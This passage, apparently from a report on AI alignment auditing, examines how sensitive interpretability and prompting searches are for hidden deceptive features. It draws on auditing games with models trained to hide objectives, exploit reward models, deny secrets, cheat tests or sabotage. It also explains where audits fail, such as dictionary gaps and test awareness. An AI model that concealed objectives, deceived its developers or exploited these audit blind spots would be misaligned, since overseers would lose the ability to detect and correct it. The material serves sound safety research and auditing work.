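Real searches raise false alarms, which make an empty result less reassuring. If the search with 60% sensitivity also reported a feature in 30% of the models that lack one, an empty result would lower the estimate from 10% to only 6.0%.

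### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

Researchers can measure a search's sensitivity only on models where somebody already knows what there is to find. In an auditing game, one team trains a known problem into a copy of a model, and other teams look for it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in March 2025, using the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier, which exploits errors in its reward model and hides that it does so.

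Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused this model, explain how its makers planted the objective. The makers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which supposedly lists 52 preferences that all reward models share. These range from harmless ones, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to harmful ones, such as not advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

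*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Inspecting SAE latents was one of the techniques that worked. But Seth and Sankarapu say the comparison was between teams with interpretability tools and a team without access to the data, so we can't tell from the result how much the latents helped and how much the data did.

Later work suggests that the SAE's training data mattered a lot. When Anthropic researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the altered model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may therefore work partly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. A developer who trained a dictionary on general text can't assume the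 teams' success rate applies, because nobody will have written documents describing an objective the model picked up by itself.

The human result also comes from only four teams studying one model, so it can show how much auditors differ but not how often they would find other objectives. Agents can repeat the game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post from July 2025, reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Just four independent attempts at 13% would give about the same rate ($1 - 0.87^4 \approx 43\%$), so the agents probably often missed the objective for shared reasons, although the pooling step may also have lost some correct answers. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the results.

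In the 2026 rerun described earlier, a text readout helped agents find the objective, while an SAE trained on general text did not reliably help. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports a success rate of 12% to 15% with the readout, four to five times that of the baselines. This is real progress for someone hoping to discover a problem, but a failed search gives very little support to a claim that no problem exists. With 15% sensitivity, it lowers the estimated probability of a problem only from 10% to 8.6%.

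More access did not always help either. Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could also search the later training data. The agents seem to have assumed that misalignment comes from later training, and they mostly searched the later data when they had it.

### Success rates by tool

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Of the four models for each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, they used a different method to train each model not to confess.

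An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with another model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with another model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with another model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
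| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries from an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering is the only tool in this table that uses the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Activation oracles did better, beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but no internal tool matched the best prompting tools. These results don't show that prompting is sufficient in general. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game in which auditors without access to the internals could not identify models that deliberately underperform.

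The averages also hide large differences between types of model. Text completion succeeded 87% and 83% of the time on the two types trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58%, so it averaged about 31% on the two types trained on conversations. A reviewer who starts at 10% would end below 2% using the rate for documents, but at about 7% using the rate for conversations. Even with the same agent and tool, the figure depends on how the behaviour was planted.

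Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar ranking of tools. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model knew the user's gender, and another followed an encoded instruction. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" let an auditor find these secrets more than 90% of the time. SAEs and other internal methods also improved on reading the transcript alone, but by less.

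A search can fail because the tool has no entry for the feature, as happened with the SAE trained without the invented documents, or because the feature is inactive during the tests. Cywiński and colleagues found that a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using the secret internally, so the auditors often had nothing to read. The auditor may also overlook the evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE in AuditBench showed latents about competitive programming, but the agent went on asking generic coding questions and never checked for cheating. The sensitivity of the whole search is therefore a product:

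$$s = P(\text{entry exists}) \times P(\text{active in tests} \mid \text{entry}) \times P(\text{auditor notices} \mid \text{active}).$$

If each probability is 80%, the search finds the feature 51% of the time. A developer who tests only the latent, for example by checking that it fires on known cases of deception, has measured at most part of what determines that rate.

### Whether planted features resemble natural ones

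The main objection to all these numbers is that they come from searches for features that researchers planted, whereas nobody plants the features that matter for safety cases. A feature that a model learns over its whole training could be harder to find than one that researchers add with brief training at the end.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave good grounds for this worry in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 33 finetuned models and the originals on unrelated web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference on just the first few tokens indicated the topic of the finetuning. An agent with this information and five exchanges with the models identified the broad topic for 91% of them, against 39% for an agent with 50 exchanges and no access to the activations. Ordinary chat training, which covers many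 topics, left little or no such trace.

This seems to happen because every training example shares a topic, so the model learns to represent that topic all the time. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removes the trace. When Minder and colleagues added as much unrelated text as planted text, their agents no longer reliably identified even the topic, though some models also learned the planted facts less well. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft, where they trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated data. This made internal methods look unrealistically effective at finding a secret word. The final version uses ten times as much unrelated data as data about the secret.

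In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters by using seven methods to give 61 models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but internal tools still revealed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original preference training, often produced the hardest models to read. Training a fresh model on the outputs of a quirky one hid the quirk even better. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the main results leave them out. The models all have about 1 billion parameters, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to large models.

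Planted features could also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers often train the altered model to deny the planted behaviour, while a natural behaviour may come with no such training. A dictionary trained only on the original model's activations may also lack a latent for a feature that exists only in the altered copy. Developers can avoid this second problem by retraining the dictionary on each copy, as they would for a model they planned to release.

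The most direct response is to test the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and find the cause by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 in 30, so the names had caused the error. The researchers then asked a second agent to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with SAEs, activation oracles or a text readout than with the transcript alone.

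They suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it shows up as a concept that isn't in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, where an auditor expects to see it. In their study, the tools' output almost always described both the cause and the behaviour, but the text readout explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

This is a problem for anyone explaining a model's behaviour, but slightly less of a problem for an absence claim, since the tools did register the relevant concepts. Registering the concept is not enough for the running example, however, because a deception latent can fire when the model is only reading about deception.

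Sensitivity measured on planted features should be adjusted downward for natural ones, but nobody knows by how much. Suppose a search has 86% sensitivity for planted features, and the reviewer thinks there is an even chance that this carries over to natural ones. If it doesn't, the reviewer expects a sensitivity of 10%. The average is 48%, so an empty result lowers a 10% estimate that a feature is present to 5.5%, instead of the 1.5% that the measured figure would give. In this case, making the planted features more realistic would help more than planting more of the same kind.

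### Measuring the developer's search

The developer in the running example can run an auditing game on its own search.

1. One team makes at least 20 copies of the model and trains each to deceive the developer in a different way, for example by hiding failed tests or exaggerating progress. It uses several training methods, mixes in plenty of unrelated data and checks that each copy really does deceive.
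2. The same team makes some harmless copies with similar amounts of extra training, to measure false alarms.
3. A second team searches every copy without knowing which ones are harmless. It uses the layer, dictionary settings, test inputs and working time of the original search, and its dictionaries see no documents that describe the planted behaviour.
4. Both teams agree beforehand on what counts as finding the deception. Afterwards, they publish the success rate for each training method as well as the average.

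*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small game at Anthropic in which a human auditor was given three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless copies. Working from an automated agent's transcripts, the auditor classified all five correctly. The saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and the audit examined behaviour rather than features, so the result is only weak evidence about how well a search would find a concealed feature. Such a game should still include the people who will do the real search, because the agent's own summary and scores flagged only one of the three saboteurs, and the human found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

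Suppose the second team finds the deception in all 20 copies. The true sensitivity could still be below 100%. The usual 95% lower bound is the value at which 20 successes out of 20 would happen only 5% of the time:

$$s^{20} = 0.05, \qquad s = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86.$$

Finding 19 out of 20 lowers the bound to 78%, and finding 12 lowers it to 39%. To reach a bound of 95%, the team would have to find 59 out of 59.

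The bound assumes that the copies are independent examples of the feature type. Searching one copy 20 times doesn't meet this assumption, and neither does searching 20 copies with the same lie. AuditBench has 896 runs per set of tools, but they cover only 14 behaviours, so the runs are not 896 independent examples. Even 20 different copies support a bound only for deception planted the way it was in those copies. The calculation accounts for chance in the sample, but not for the possibility that natural deception looks different inside the model.

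### Rewriting the developer's claim

The developer's original sentence was "No latent labelled 'deceiving the developer' was active in our tests." A better version takes several changes.

The developer should first choose which of the first section's three senses of absence it means. The evidence could at most support the claim that the model did not use a feature for deceiving the developer during the tests. The sentence becomes "We did not detect the model using a feature for deceiving us during our tests."

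The reported result also needs to include the layer and the method, because a feature that is easy to read at one layer can be unreadable at another. For a dictionary, the developer should give the number of alive latents, the training text, the average number of active latents per token and the number of seeds. The developer should also say which tasks the tests included and whether the model had any opportunity to deceive, since "our tests" could mean 5,000 coding tasks or 50 trivia questions.

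The measured sensitivity comes next, with its lower bound, the false alarms and the kinds of deception it covers. With invented numbers, the full statement might read:

> We found no sign that the model was deceiving us in 5,000 coding tasks, each of which ended with a report on failed tests. We read the residual stream at layer 40 of 80 with a linear probe and ten sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. Each autoencoder had about 50,000 alive latents, with 200 active per token, and we trained them on general text and chat transcripts. In a blind trial, the same team used the same tools and found deception in 12 of the 20 copies of the model where we had planted it, with a false alarm on 1 of 10 harmless copies. The sensitivity is therefore about 60%, with a 95% lower bound of 39%, for deception planted by the three training methods we used. We do not know the sensitivity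 for deception that arises in ordinary training. Our result does not show that the model lacks a feature for deceiving us, or that it would not use one in other kinds of work.

This wording is much longer than the original and sounds weaker, but a reviewer can use it to update an estimate. A reviewer who started at 10% and accepted the trial as representative would lower the estimate to 4.7%, allowing for the false alarms, or to 7.0% using the lower bound on sensitivity. The reviewer couldn't calculate either number from the original sentence. If the developer also lets an outside party repeat the trial, the claim avoids one of the two faults that make a claim fragile in Seth and Sankarapu's sense.

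### A checklist for reviewers

| Check | Result that should lower confidence |
|---|---|
| Which directions did the developer search? | It searched only single coordinates of the residual stream, which a rotation can change without affecting the output. |
| Does a linear probe detect the concept? | A probe separates known cases of deception, but no latent does. |
| Was the dictionary large enough? | It lacks latents for things the model plainly knows, as Claude 3 Sonnet's did for many London boroughs, or doubling its size adds many novel latents. |
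| Does the latent fire on new examples? | It stays silent on some of them, or a narrower latent fires instead. |
| Does the latent return when the developer retrains? | It appears with some seeds and not others. |
| Did the model suspect a test? | Its behaviour gets worse when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested. |
| Did removing the direction leave the behaviour unchanged? | A new probe can still read the concept afterwards. |
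| How many planted features did the search find? | The developer never measured this, or the rate is much lower for some training methods than for others. |
| Was the trial blind? | The auditors knew what to look for, or their dictionary's training text described it. |
| What happened with harmless copies? | The auditors flagged them nearly as often as the deceptive ones. |
| Can an outsider repeat the search? | The developer won't give anyone access to the activations, the dictionaries or the planted copies. |
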